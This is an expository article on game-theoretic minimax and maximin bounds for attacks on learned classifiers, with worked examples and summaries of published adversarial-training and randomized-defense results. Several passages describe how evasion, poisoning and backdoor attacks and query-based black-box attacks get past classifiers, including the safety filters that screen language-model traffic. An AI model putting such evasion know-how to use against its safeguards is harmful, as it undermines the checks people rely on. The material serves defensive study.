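# Best-case and worst-case performance bounds in attack-defense games over a learned classifier

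## The game between an attacker and a classifier

A classifier is a rule that assigns each case to one of a fixed number of categories. A learned classifier gets its rule from data. A training algorithm takes labeled examples and adjusts the rule until it makes few mistakes on them. The simplest classifiers have two categories, harmful and harmless, and flag the cases they put in the harmful category. Email providers use such classifiers against spam, banks use them against card fraud, and security firms use them against malware. Companies that run large language models use them to screen what users ask and what the models answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes such a filter for the company's Claude models. A probe that needs little compute reads the model's internal activations in every exchange, and a stronger classifier checks the exchanges that the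 probe marks as suspicious. The filter refused 0.05% of harmless queries over one month of live traffic.

All of these classifiers have opponents. Most learning algorithms assume that the cases a classifier handles after deployment come from the same source as the training examples, and a spammer who rewrites messages until they get through deliberately breaks that assumption. Attack-defense games model this conflict as a game in which the defender chooses a classifier and the attacker chooses how to tamper with the data. Game theory then bounds the classifier's error from above by the most that an attacker can inflict on the best defense, and from below by the least that the best attack is sure to cause.

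### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training data

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks by the stage at which they happen. An evasion attack alters the input to a trained classifier without changing the classifier. ID.me, a company whose face recognition several US state agencies used to verify identities, counted more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. People wore masks or held up deepfakes or pictures of someone else.

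A poisoning attack comes earlier and corrupts the training data. In one of the first attacks on spam filters, the attacker sent spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages associated the ordinary words with spam and began to block legitimate mail. Some attackers need to act both during and after training. To plant and use a backdoor, for example, an attacker adds a small patch and a false label to some training images, then shows the same patch to the finished classifier.

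Evasion and poisoning attacks lead to different games. Under evasion, the defender chooses a finished classifier and the attacker manipulates its inputs. Under poisoning, the attacker acts before the classifier exists, so the defender chooses a training procedure instead, and the resulting classifier depends partly on what the attacker did.

### Early history

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, gave an early formal account of evasion as a game. Their adversary could alter spam but not legitimate mail, was penalized for every change, and in the simplest scenario could add about twenty words per message. On a collection with 481 spam messages, a standard naive Bayes filter (which adds up the evidence from each word separately) missed 94 before any tampering and all 481 after it. A filter that anticipated the tampering missed 93. This result favors the defense,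 since the adversary had planned against the standard filter and did not know that the defender had replaced it. A year later Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called it unrealistic to assume that attackers know the classifier perfectly, and showed how a spammer could learn enough about a simple filter to get around it. In Brückner and Scheffer's *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (2011), the learner commits to a filter first, and the sender sees it and responds. They trained filters on old mail and tested them on later mail from four collections. On the three that ran over several years, the game-based filters generally beat ordinary ones. On the fourth, which covered about three months, they gained little, which Brückner and Scheffer attribute to the mail having hardly changed in that time.

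### Strategies and risk

The defender picks a classifier f from a defense set, which contains every classifier the analysis allows, such as a given neural network with any setting of its weights. The attacker picks an attack a from an attack set. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) analyzes a version in which the attacker may move every input by up to a fixed distance but cannot change its true label. An attack here specifies how the attacker will change the input in every possible case. A pure strategy is a single fixed choice of classifier or attack, and a mixed strategy is a random draw from several choices with set probabilities.

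Once both players have chosen, the outcome is one number, the risk:

R(f, a) = E[ loss( f(a(x, y)), y ) ]

Here x is a case drawn from the data, y is its true label, a(x, y) is what the attacker turns the case into, and E is the average over all cases. The attack does not change y, because a spam message with twenty extra words is still spam. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, the risk is the expected error rate. Other losses fit the same formula. For example, Dalvi and colleagues assigned a loss of 1 to letting a spam message through and 10, 100 or 1,000 to blocking a legitimate one. In a poisoning game, the risk is the loss of the classifier trained on the corrupted data.

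The risk depends on both the classifier and the attack. Hamm and Mehra (2017), in *Machine vs Machine*, trained a neural network to read handwritten digits and got an error rate of 2.6% on clean images. They then attacked it by shifting each pixel by 0.2, on a scale from −1 to 1, in whichever direction raised the network's loss, and the error rate rose to 93.3%. After they retrained the network on a mixture of clean and altered images, all with correct labels, the error rate on images altered by the original attack fell to 1.1%. But when they recomputed the attack against the retrained network, it worked again. Each error rate applies to one pair of classifier and attack, so there is no single "true" error rate under attack. The 1.1% applies only when the attacker doesn't update the attack after the network is retrained.

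The game is usually also assumed to be zero-sum. The attacker wants to maximize R and the defender wants to minimize it, so whatever one gains the other loses. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) formulates robust training this way, with the defender choosing a classifier to minimize the error that the attacker maximizes through small changes to the input, and describes the game as the starting point for many training algorithms. The assumption is convenient because one number describes the outcome for both sides. It is also pessimistic, because an attacker such as a fraudster wants money, which is not quite the same as wanting the bank's error rate to be high.

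### Who moves first and who knows what

In a leader-follower game, also called a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the choice. Brückner and Scheffer make the defender the leader, while Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, make the attacker the leader. They describe a detector that raises an alarm when a computer sends more than a certain number of emails a day. The malware writer reduces the number of spam messages each machine sends. The defender then sees the new volume and lowers the threshold, but not so far that ordinary users set off the alarm.

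Brückner and Scheffer object to this order because an adversary would hardly disclose how future data will differ from past data and then wait for the defender to adjust. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues reply in effect that defenders do retune their classifiers once the data shift, and that they have already chosen what to monitor before the game begins. The disagreement seems to be mostly about time scales. A provider that retrains its spam filter every night moves second when it responds to last week's campaign, but it also moves first because tomorrow's spammers can adapt to the new filter.

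The timing of the moves matters only if it affects what a player knows about the other's choice. If neither player learns the other's choice before acting, the game is simultaneous even when one acts a month earlier. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows everything about the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the answers. In gray-box attacks, which lie in between, the attacker may, for example, know a network's design but not its weights.

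Keeping the classifier secret may not make the game simultaneous, because an attacker who can query the classifier can learn about it. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. Assuming that the attacker sees everything is therefore cautious but plausible. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) computes the attacker's expected payoff both when neither player sees the other's choice and when the attacker sees the defense before responding. Where the second payoff is higher, the attacker benefits from the defender's openness.

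### A two-classifier example

Meunier and colleagues open their analysis with an example small enough to work by hand. A slightly adapted version shows how the bounds behave. Each case is a point on the number line. Half of all cases are harmless and lie at 0. The other half are harmful, with a quarter of all cases at −1 and a quarter at +1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1.

The defender chooses between two classifiers. Classifier f1 flags only points below −1/2, and f2 flags only points above +1/2, so each catches one harmful group and misses the other.

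On the attacker's side there are three attacks to consider:

- a0 changes nothing.
- a1 moves the harmless points to +1 and the harmful ones to 0.
- a2 moves the harmless points to −1 and the harmful ones to 0.

Under a0, classifier f1 flags the harmful quarter at −1, passes the harmless half at 0, and misses the harmful quarter at +1, so its risk is 1/4. Classifier f2 flags the quarter at +1 and misses the one at −1, so its risk is also 1/4.

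Under a1, every harmful point sits at 0 and every harmless point sits at +1. Neither classifier flags points at 0, so both miss the entire harmful half, which adds 1/2 to each classifier's risk. Classifier f1 does not flag points at +1 either, so it makes no further mistakes and its risk is 1/2. Classifier f2 flags everything above +1/2, including the entire harmless half, so it gets every case wrong and its risk is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.

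Under attack a2, the harmful half again escapes both classifiers, and the harmless half sits at −1, where f1 flags it and f2 does not. So the risk is 1 for f1 and 1/2 for f2.

| Risk R(f, a) | a0: no change | a1: harmless to +1, harmful to 0 | a2: harmless to −1, harmful to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1: flags below −1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 |
| f2: flags above +1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

The limit of 1 allows infinitely many other attacks, but the attacker can do just as well with only a1 and a2. Harmful points at 0 already get past both classifiers. A harmless point cannot lie both below −1/2 and above +1/2, so any fixed rule for moving the harmless points can cause false alarms in at most one of the two classifiers, and a1 or a2 does at least as much damage.

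The risks in the table depend on the attacker's ability to tamper with harmless cases and on the defender's narrow choice of classifiers. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model could not tamper with harmless cases. Without that ability, the attacker's best plan is to move the harmful points to 0, which gives a risk of 1/2 against either classifier; the 1s in the table are all due to false alarms. A classifier that flags nothing would err on exactly the harmful half under every attack, so it would score 1/2 in all three columns. It is useless as a filter, but under attack it does as well as the better of f1 and f2. The defense set leaves it out, and a different defense set would give a different game on the same data.

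Without an attacker, f1 and f2 are equally good. Under attack, the defender chooses between the two classifiers and the attacker chooses which way to move the harmless points. Each would like to know the other's choice before making their own.

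## Best case and worst case for each player

A defender who deploys f1 can bound the risk without knowing anything about the attacker. The entries for f1 are 1/4, 1/2 and 1, so the risk will be between 1/4 and 1. Every defense has such a range, from its risk under the weakest attack in the attack set to its risk under the strongest. Every attack also has a range, from the risk it causes against the best defense to the risk it causes against the worst.

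| Risk R(f, a) | a0 | a1 | a2 | Range of the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/4 to 1 |
| f2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 to 1 |
| Range of the attack | 1/4 only | 1/2 to 1 | 1/2 to 1 | |

The ranges don't show which attack works against which classifier. Classifiers f1 and f2 have the same range, and so do attacks a1 and a2, yet each of these attacks does twice as much harm to one classifier as to the other.

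The weakest attack in the example is a0, which changes nothing, but some attacks do less harm than no attack. Suppose the attacker could move points by 2 instead of 1 and expected the defender to use f2. Moving every harmful point to −1 and every harmless point to +1 would make f2 misclassify every point. If the defender had deployed f1 instead, the same attack would make f1 classify every point correctly, and the risk would be 0. The low end of a defense's risk range can therefore depend on the attacker guessing the wrong defense, so a defender should not plan on it.

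### Minimax and maximin risk

An attacker who sees the defense picks the highest entry in its row. A defender who expects this should choose the row whose highest entry is lowest. The resulting number is the minimax risk:

minimax risk = min over f of [ max over a of R(f, a) ]

In the example, the highest entry in each row is 1, so the minimax risk is 1. An attacker who sees which classifier the defender has committed to can make either one wrong every time.

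If the attacker commits first, the defender picks the lowest entry in the attack's column. The attacker should then choose the column whose lowest entry is highest, which gives the maximin risk:

maximin risk = max over a of [ min over f of R(f, a) ]

The lowest entries are 1/4 for a0 and 1/2 for both a1 and a2, so the maximin risk is 1/2. In both formulas, the operation inside the brackets belongs to the player who has already seen the other's choice. Brown University's *Handout 2 for Zero Sum Games* calls this the "information advantage".

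These two numbers always fall in the same order, between the lowest and highest cells of the table:

lowest cell ≤ maximin risk ≤ minimax risk ≤ highest cell

To prove the middle inequality, take any defense f and any attack a. The cell R(f, a) lies in the column of a, so it is at least as high as the lowest entry in that column. It also lies in the row of f, so it is at most as high as the highest entry in that row. Hence

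lowest entry in the column of a ≤ R(f, a) ≤ highest entry in the row of f

This holds for every pair, so no column's lowest entry can exceed any row's highest entry. The maximin risk is one column's lowest entry and the minimax risk is one row's highest entry, so the maximin risk cannot exceed the minimax risk. The outer inequalities hold because both risks are entries in the table. With infinitely many strategies, a highest or lowest entry may not exist, but the same argument works with least upper bounds and greatest lower bounds.

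Karlin and Peres (2015), in *Game Theory, Alive*, give a shorter argument in words. One player can guarantee gaining at least the maximin, and the other can guarantee losing no more than the minimax. If the maximin were larger than the minimax, the two guarantees could not both hold.

For the two classifiers, the chain is 1/4 ≤ 1/2 ≤ 1 ≤ 1. The duality gap, which is the minimax risk minus the maximin risk, is 1/2, so the order of moves changes the risk by that amount. If the players could keep revising their choices, they would cycle forever. The attacker answers f1 with a2, the defender switches to f2, the attacker switches to a1, and the defender goes back to f1. A Brown University example has a similar cycle in a four-by-four game whose two values are −2 and 2.

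Some games have no gap because they contain a saddle point, which in a table of risks is a cell that is both the highest in its row and the lowest in its column. Neither player gains by moving away from it, even knowing the other's choice. But Karlin and Peres note that the inequality is usually strict when players cannot randomize.

### What each player has to know

Hamm and Mehra relate these quantities in a five-part lemma. In what follows, A(f) is the attacker's best response to f, and F(a) is the defender's best response to a. f\* is a defense that achieves the minimax risk, and a\* is an attack that achieves the maximin risk.

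1. R(f, A(f)) ≥ R(f, a). No attack does more harm to a given defense than the best response to it. To play that response the attacker has to know the defense. An attacker who sees f1 plays a2 and raises the risk to 1.
2. R(f\*, A(f\*)) ≤ R(f, A(f)). If the attacker will see the defense and respond optimally, no defense does better than f\*. The defender does not need to know which attack is coming, but does need to know the attack set and the risk for every pair of strategies.
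3. R(F(a), a) ≤ R(f, a). No defense does better against a given attack than the best response to it. Here the defender has to know the attack. A defender who sees a2 plays f2 and holds the risk to 1/2.
4. R(F(a\*), a\*) ≥ R(F(a), a). If the defender will see the attack and respond optimally, no attack does more harm than a\*. The attacker needs to know the defense set and the risks, but not which classifier the defender will choose.
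5. R(F(a\*), a\*) ≤ R(f\*, A(f\*)). Maximin risk is never higher than minimax risk. This compares two games with opposite orders of play, so it holds whatever the players know in any actual game.

(The printed lemma has F(a) instead of F(a\*) on the left of part 4. That version is also true, and it follows from the one above.)

The range from maximin to minimax risk does not contain every possible outcome, although Hamm and Mehra say that the lemma gives the range of possible risks. Whatever the other player does, a defender who plays f\* keeps the risk at or below the minimax risk, and an attacker who plays a\* keeps it at or above the maximin risk. The risk is guaranteed to fall within the range only if both players use these strategies. For example, when the attacker plays a0, the risk is 1/4, below the maximin risk of 1/2.

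Hamm and Mehra note that the actual risk can be lower than the minimax risk if the attacker plays badly or does not know the defense exactly, and higher than the maximin risk if the defender plays badly or does not know the attack. They consider a defender who knows the attack "not very realistic" and use the maximin risk mainly as a lower bound. They also warn that the lemma applies to exact optima, while the available algorithms for deep networks find only local ones. The "minimax" defense found by training may therefore not be f\*.

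### Three meanings of "best case"

A classifier's "best-case performance" under attack can refer to the opponent's strength, the opponent's knowledge, or the defender's own play. In the example, these three meanings give different numbers.

A weak opponent lacks the skill or tools for a strong attack. If the attacker can manage only a0, the risk is 1/4 for either classifier. A vendor could truthfully advertise f1 as having a best-case error rate of 25%, but any competent attacker would raise that rate.

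In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026), the defender's best case is an attacker who is uninformed but may be perfectly competent. The attacker is already inside a computer network, and the defender chooses which nodes to protect. In the pessimistic scenario, the attacker learns exactly which nodes are protected and plans a route around them. In the optimistic scenario, the attacker has only a probabilistic belief about which nodes are protected.

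Hiding the choice of classifier makes the worst case less likely but still possible. An attacker who knows that the defender uses either f1 or f2, but not which, has to guess between a1 and a2. A right guess gives a risk of 1, and a wrong guess gives 1/2. An attacker limited to a0 cannot cause the worst case.

"Best" can also describe the defender's own choice. Hamm and Mehra call f\* the best worst-case defense, meaning the row that gives the defender the lowest risk against a strong, fully informed opponent. In the example, that risk is 1, the highest number in the table.

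Under maximin risk, the attacker is strong but cannot see the defense, and the defender has the further advantage of seeing the attack before responding. A provider that retrains its spam filter every night is briefly in the defender's position.

### How the strategy sets move the bounds

Both bounds depend on which strategies the analysis includes. Adding an attack can raise them but cannot lower them. Each row gets another entry, so its highest entry cannot fall, and neither can the minimax risk. The attacker also gets another column to choose from, while the lowest entries of the existing columns stay the same, so the maximin risk cannot fall either. By the same reasoning, adding a defense can lower the bounds but cannot raise them.

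Suppose an analyst of the two-classifier game overlooks a2. The highest entry is then 1/2 for f1 and 1 for f2, so the defender picks f1 and appears to guarantee a risk of 1/2. The maximin risk is also 1/2, so the gap is zero and f1 against a1 is a saddle point. However, an attacker who thinks of a2 can raise the risk of f1 to 1. A gap of zero shows that the players cannot do better with the listed strategies, but it is not evidence that the list is complete.

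Leaving out a0 would have changed neither the minimax nor the maximin risk, because a1 and a2 each do at least as much damage against both classifiers. Karlin and Peres call a strategy like a0 dominated. Attack a1 does not dominate a2, although the two have the same range, because a2 does more damage to f1.

Suppose the defense set also includes f0, the classifier that flags nothing and has a risk of 1/2 under every attack.

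| Risk R(f, a) | a0 | a1 | a2 | Highest in row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| f2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| f0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Lowest in column | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | |

Adding f0 lowers the minimax risk from 1 to 1/2, which closes the gap because the maximin risk was already 1/2. Choosing between f1 and f2 by a coin toss also enlarges the defense set, but it guarantees only a risk of at most 3/4. The new guarantee applies only to f0, and a defender who sticks with f1 can still have a risk of 1. If nobody attacks, however, f0 is wrong twice as often as f1 or f2. Minimax risk measures only the worst case, so it does not reflect the harmful cases a defender catches when there is no attack.

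The gap between minimax and maximin risk, however, can widen or narrow as defenses are added. With f1 as the only defense, both risks are 1. Adding f2 lowers the maximin risk to 1/2 but leaves the minimax risk at 1, which opens a gap. Then adding f0 closes the gap.

### Larger limits and more kinds of attack

The most common way to enlarge an attack set is to raise the limit on how far the attacker may move each input. In the example, when the limit is below 1/2, the attacker cannot move a harmless point below −1/2 or a harmful point at −1 out of the flagged region, so the risk of f1 stays at 1/4. Once the limit exceeds 1/2, the attacker can do both and the risk jumps to 1. Raising the limit from 0.6 to 1 does not change it further. The risk of f0 is 1/2 at every one of these limits, so f1 has the better worst case when the limit is below 1/2, and f0 does when it is above 1/2.

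The same reversals happen with real classifiers. Standard benchmarks rank defenses at one fixed limit, and Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, examined how the ranking of published defenses changes as the limit varies. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, 17 defenses moved at least five places when the limit, measured as Euclidean distance, differed from the benchmark's reference value. A claim that one defense has a lower worst-case risk than another is therefore incomplete without the limit.

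An attack set can also grow to include new kinds of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, describe a task with two equally common labels, one strong clue to the label, and many weak clues that each lean slightly toward it. One attacker may shift every clue by a small amount. Another may make changes up to a fixed total, all of which can go into a single clue. A classifier that uses only the strong clue withstands the small shifts but fails when the second attacker concentrates on that clue. Adding up the weak clues instead protects the classifier from the concentrated change, but leaves it vulnerable to small shifts in all of them at once.

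A defender can resist either attacker alone, but Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can usefully resist both. Every classifier's worst-case error rates under the two kinds of attack average at least 1/2, and an attacker who can choose between them for each input causes at least that much error. A counterpart of f0 that always gives the same answer also has an error rate of 1/2, so no defense against the combined attack set can do better. The task is artificial, but resisting several kinds of attack was also harder in their experiments with images, where networks trained against several kinds usually had 5–10% more error than networks trained against each kind separately.

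Even a list of every separate kind of attack may be incomplete, because an attacker can combine them. Tramèr and Boneh prove that, for some linear classifiers, an attacker who combines a weaker rotation with weaker noise does more harm than one who must choose between the two at full strength.

### Bounds from incomplete lists

Nobody can list every attack or every classifier, so Scionis and colleagues work with a pool of each. For each input, they take the smallest harmful change that any attack in the pool has found, and they call these results together a model's attack frontier. An untried attack might find a smaller change, so the frontier can overstate the model's robustness. Their defense frontier is the highest robustness that any model in the pool achieves at each limit on the size of the change.

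The defense frontier is in effect the minimax risk for the pools of attacks and classifiers. Missing attacks make it too low and missing classifiers make it too high, so it bounds the minimax risk of the full game only if one of the pools is complete.

García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, let the defender use any classifier that can reasonably be defined mathematically, including those that assign a probability to each category instead of choosing one. Every family of classifiers that a developer might train, such as neural networks of a certain design, is a subset of this set. The minimax risk over all classifiers is therefore a lower bound on the minimax risk of each family under the same attacks. It can also be easier to compute than the minimax risk of one particular family. If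 a developer can prove that a network's worst-case risk is already close to this bound, switching to another kind of classifier cannot lower that risk by much.

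## When randomization makes the two bounds meet

Tossing a coin to choose between f1 and f2 is a mixed strategy. The attacker may know that the coin is fair, but not how it will land.

In general, the defender gives each classifier a probability p(f), and the attacker gives each attack a probability q(a). The risk of such a pair of mixed strategies is the average over both draws:

R(p, q) = sum over all f and a of p(f) × q(a) × R(f, a)

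In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that the two bounds always meet if both players may randomize and each has finitely many pure strategies:

min over p of [ max over q of R(p, q) ] = max over q of [ min over p of R(p, q) ]

When the two bounds are equal, the number they share is the value of the game. It then doesn't matter who moves first, provided the second player sees only the first player's probabilities and not the result of the draw.

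### Solving the two-classifier game

Suppose the defender uses f1 with probability p and f2 otherwise. The average risk is 1/4 under a0, 1 − p/2 under a1, and 1/2 + p/2 under a2. As p grows, the risk falls under a1 and rises under a2, so the worst-case risk is lowest where the two are equal. This happens at p = 1/2, where both risks are 3/4.

Similarly, if the attacker plays a1 with probability q and a2 otherwise, the risk is 1 − q/2 against f1 and 1/2 + q/2 against f2. The defender would pick the classifier with the lower risk, so the attacker maximizes that lower risk by setting q = 1/2, which again gives 3/4. Putting any weight on a0 would only reduce the risk. The value of the game is therefore 3/4, halfway between the pure bounds of 1/2 and 1.

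By randomizing, the defender lowers the minimax risk from 1 to 3/4, and the attacker raises the maximin risk from 1/2 to 3/4. If only the defender could randomize, an attacker who had to move first could still guarantee a risk of only 1/2, leaving a gap of 1/4. The player who moves second never needs to randomize, because the result of a mixed response is an average of the results of pure ones, and at least one of those pure responses does as well as the average.

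The attacker can also move every harmful point to 0 and toss the coin separately for each harmless point, sending it to +1 or −1 with equal probability. The two categories have then swapped places exactly, so knowing the attacker's plan doesn't help a defender who has only f1 and f2.

### Games without a value

Von Neumann's theorem does not cover most games over a classifier, because an attacker can move an input to infinitely many places and a neural network's weights can take infinitely many values. Some infinite games have no value. Suppose each player names a whole number and the higher number wins. Whoever commits first loses almost every time, even with a mixed strategy, because the opponent can name a number that the mix almost never exceeds. If a win for the attacker counts as a risk of 1, the minimax risk is 1 and the maximin risk is 0.

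Irving Glicksberg showed in 1952 that a game has a value, and both players have optimal mixed strategies, if the strategy sets are compact and the payoff is continuous. Roughly, a set is compact if a sequence of strategies in it cannot run off to infinity or approach a limit outside the set. Capping the size of each change keeps the attacker's strategy set compact. But the error rate is not continuous, because the loss jumps from 0 to 1 when an input crosses the classifier's decision boundary.

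Such jumps can leave a game without a value, as Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe showed in 1957. In their game, the attacker picks a number x and the defender a number y, both from 0 to 1. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1 like a risk, the payoff is 0 if y lies strictly between x and x + 1/2, 1/2 if y equals x or x + 1/2, and 1 otherwise. The attacker can guarantee an average risk of at least 2/3 by choosing 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. The defender can keep the average at or below 5/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 or 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Neither can guarantee a better result, so even with randomization a gap of 1/21 remains between the two bounds.

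### A theorem for classifiers

Meunier and colleagues proved that the evasion game has a value when both players may randomize, the defender over classifiers and the attacker over the points it can move each input to. The loss must be bounded, and it must be upper semicontinuous in the input, meaning that wherever it jumps, it takes the higher value at the jump. For the ordinary error rate, this means counting an input exactly on the decision boundary as a mistake. With that convention, neural networks built from continuous functions satisfy the conditions.

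The proof describes each attack by the distribution of altered data it produces, rather than by a rule for moving each point. The set of distributions the attacker can reach is compact, and it is convex because the attacker can reach any blend of two reachable distributions by randomizing between them. The defender's mixtures form a convex set for the same reason. The risk is linear in each player's mixture, and upper semicontinuity guarantees that a worst attack exists. A theorem by Ky Fan then shows that the two bounds are equal. Unlike Glicksberg's theorem, Fan's requires compactness on only one side, so the set of defenses need not be compact.

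Fan's theorem does not apply to Sion and Wolfe's game because a tie counts as half a loss. If a tie counted as a full loss for the defender, the theorem would apply and the gap between the two bounds would disappear.

Randomization supplies the convexity, because tossing a coin to choose between f1 and f2 creates a classifier whose risk under every attack is the average of theirs. No fixed classifier in the example has this property. Meunier and colleagues also show that the defender does not need to randomize if the classifiers' parameters form a convex set and the loss is a convex function of them. They add that this result is of limited use, because earlier work had shown that no convex loss is a good substitute for the error rate under attack.

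The defender may have no optimal strategy even when the gap is zero. Suppose the harmless half of the cases lies at 0 and the harmful half is spread evenly between 2 and 3. The attacker can again move points by at most 1, and the defender flags everything above a threshold t. If t is slightly above 1, no harmless point can reach the threshold, and the attacker can hide only the harmful points between 2 and 1 + t. The risk is then (t − 1)/2, which the defender can make arbitrarily small. But at t = 1 the attacker can put every harmless point exactly on the boundary, and the risk jumps to 1/2. The value of this game is therefore 0, but no threshold or mixture of thresholds achieves it.

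The theorem therefore guarantees an optimal attack but, in general, only approximately optimal defenses. For any positive tolerance, some mixture of classifiers comes within that tolerance of the game's value. An exact equilibrium, meaning a saddle point in mixed strategies, exists if the defender has finitely many classifiers, or if the parameter set is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the parameters, so that it takes the lower value at a jump. The error rate is generally not lower semicontinuous if boundary cases count as mistakes.

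### Learning a mixture

Knowing that a good mixture exists does not tell the defender how to find it. For a finite list of classifiers, Meunier and colleagues start with equal weights and repeat two steps. They compute the best attack on the current mixture, then shift weight away from the classifiers that this attack hurts most. After T rounds with L classifiers and losses of at most M, the best mixture so far is within

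2δ + 2M√L / √T

of the optimum, where δ is the error in computing the attacks. With two classifiers, a maximum loss of 1 and perfect attacks, getting within 0.01 takes 80,000 rounds by this bound. Perfect attacks are themselves a strong assumption, since finding the best attack on a mixture is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known efficient method solves every case. A second version of the algorithm therefore replaces the exact search with a smoothed average over randomly sampled attacks.

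They first tested the algorithms on data similar to the two-classifier example, with one category in a central cloud and the other in two clouds, one on each side. The best mixture of ten random linear classifiers had a strictly lower risk than the best single one when the attacker could move points by more than 2. However, they used only classifiers with a training error below 0.4, which excludes any counterpart of f0.

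For images, they used a heuristic called Adversarial Training for Mixtures. It trains several networks in turn on images altered to fool the current mixture, and adjusts the mixture's weights between rounds. With one network, this is ordinary adversarial training. They trained mixtures of up to four networks on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel to change by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range, and adapted the final attacks to target the whole mixture. Under attack, the mixtures were a little over one percentage point more accurate than a single network, and they lost no accuracy on clean images. Training two networks took about four times as long as training one, and training four took about twelve times as long. They ran each setup twice and kept the better run, so a difference of one point could be partly luck.

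An earlier result looked much stronger. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) combined an adversarially trained network with a second network trained on images that fooled the first. The defender used the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, and the attacker knew these probabilities. On CIFAR-10, this method, called Boosted Adversarial Training, kept 55% accuracy under attack, against 42% for an adversarially trained network alone.

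Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reran both methods alongside their own, FRAT, in *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*. FRAT updates the networks and their weights together, and trains them on attacks that include random noise. They tested with two attacks based on different loss functions and counted an image as correct only if the classifier labeled it correctly under both. CIFAR-100 is a similar collection of photographs with 100 categories instead of ten.

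| Training method | Networks | Clean CIFAR-10 | Attacked CIFAR-10 | Attacked CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1 | 80.6% | 47.6% | 23.2% |
| Boosted Adversarial Training | 2 | 80.6% | 45.0% | 22.5% |
| Adversarial Training for Mixtures | 4 | 79.2% | 47.3% | 24.2% |
| FRAT | 4 | 81.6% | 49.4% | 25.5% |

In this comparison, Boosted Adversarial Training does worse than a single network. It scored 53.3% to the single network's 49.7% when the attack used the same loss function as its own training, but 45.2% to 48.1% when the attack used the other loss function. The large gain in 2020 therefore seems to have depended on the attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023) likewise note in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* that existing methods for building such mixtures are more vulnerable than first claimed. FRAT beats a single network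 by about two points on each dataset, but each training step on CIFAR-10 took more than four times as long.

### The draw has to stay secret

All these guarantees assume that the attacker does not know which classifier will handle a given input. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) assumes a white-box attacker, except that the attacker can neither predict nor influence the random draw of the classifier. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) requires the draw to be independent of the input for the same reason. If the system computed its choice from the input, an attacker could adjust the input until the system selected the weaker classifier. In the two-classifier game, an attacker who learns the draw can raise the risk back to 1.

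The guarantee of 3/4 is also an average over coin tosses. If a defender tosses the coin once and uses the selected defense for a year, the error rate that year is either 1/2 or 1 against an attacker who has committed to a1 or a2. Tossing again for every input brings the long-run error rate close to 3/4, but an attacker who can resubmit an input then gets a new toss each time.

In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) consider an attacker who observes unlimited decisions from a randomized filter and fits a single classifier to them. If the defender switches between two classifiers that disagree on a share Δ of inputs, and uses one of them with probability p, the attacker's classifier is wrong on a share Δ × min(p, 1 − p) of inputs. An even split maximizes this error, but the defender then uses the less accurate classifier half the time.

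Balancing these two effects leads to an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose the classifiers have error rates of 10% and 6% and disagree on 12% of inputs. The defender should split evenly if confusing the attacker gets more than a quarter of the total weight, and should otherwise use only the better classifier. Vorobeychik and Li found a similar pattern when they modeled the attacks directly. An even split was best against targeted attacks, and a single classifier was usually best against indiscriminate ones. But their attacker manipulates one classifier at a time, while the minimax calculation assumes an attacker who has worked out the probabilities and can plan against the mixture as a whole.

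### Whether a fixed classifier can do as well

Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact formula for what mixing gains:

worst-case risk of the mixture = average worst-case risk of its members − matching penny gap

The last term takes its name from a children's game in which one player tries to match the other's coin. For each case, it is the share of classifiers the attacker could fool one at a time, minus the largest share a single change could fool together. In the example, f1 and f2 each have a worst-case risk of 1. The attacker can fool either one on a harmless point, but fooling f1 and fooling f2 require moves in opposite directions, so the gap for harmless points is 1 − 1/2 = 1/2. Moving a harmful point to 0 fools both, so the gap for harmful points is 0. Harmless points are half the data, so the average gap is 1/4, and the mixture's risk is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4.

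Mixing is useless if the same change always fools every vulnerable classifier. This happens, for example, when the classifiers flag the same region expanded by different amounts. At the other extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe a single data point and infinitely many linear classifiers, each of which the attacker can fool with a different change. Each classifier alone has a worst-case risk of 1, but a suitable mixture has a risk of 0. A classifier that always names the point's category would also have a risk of 0, but it is not in the defense set.

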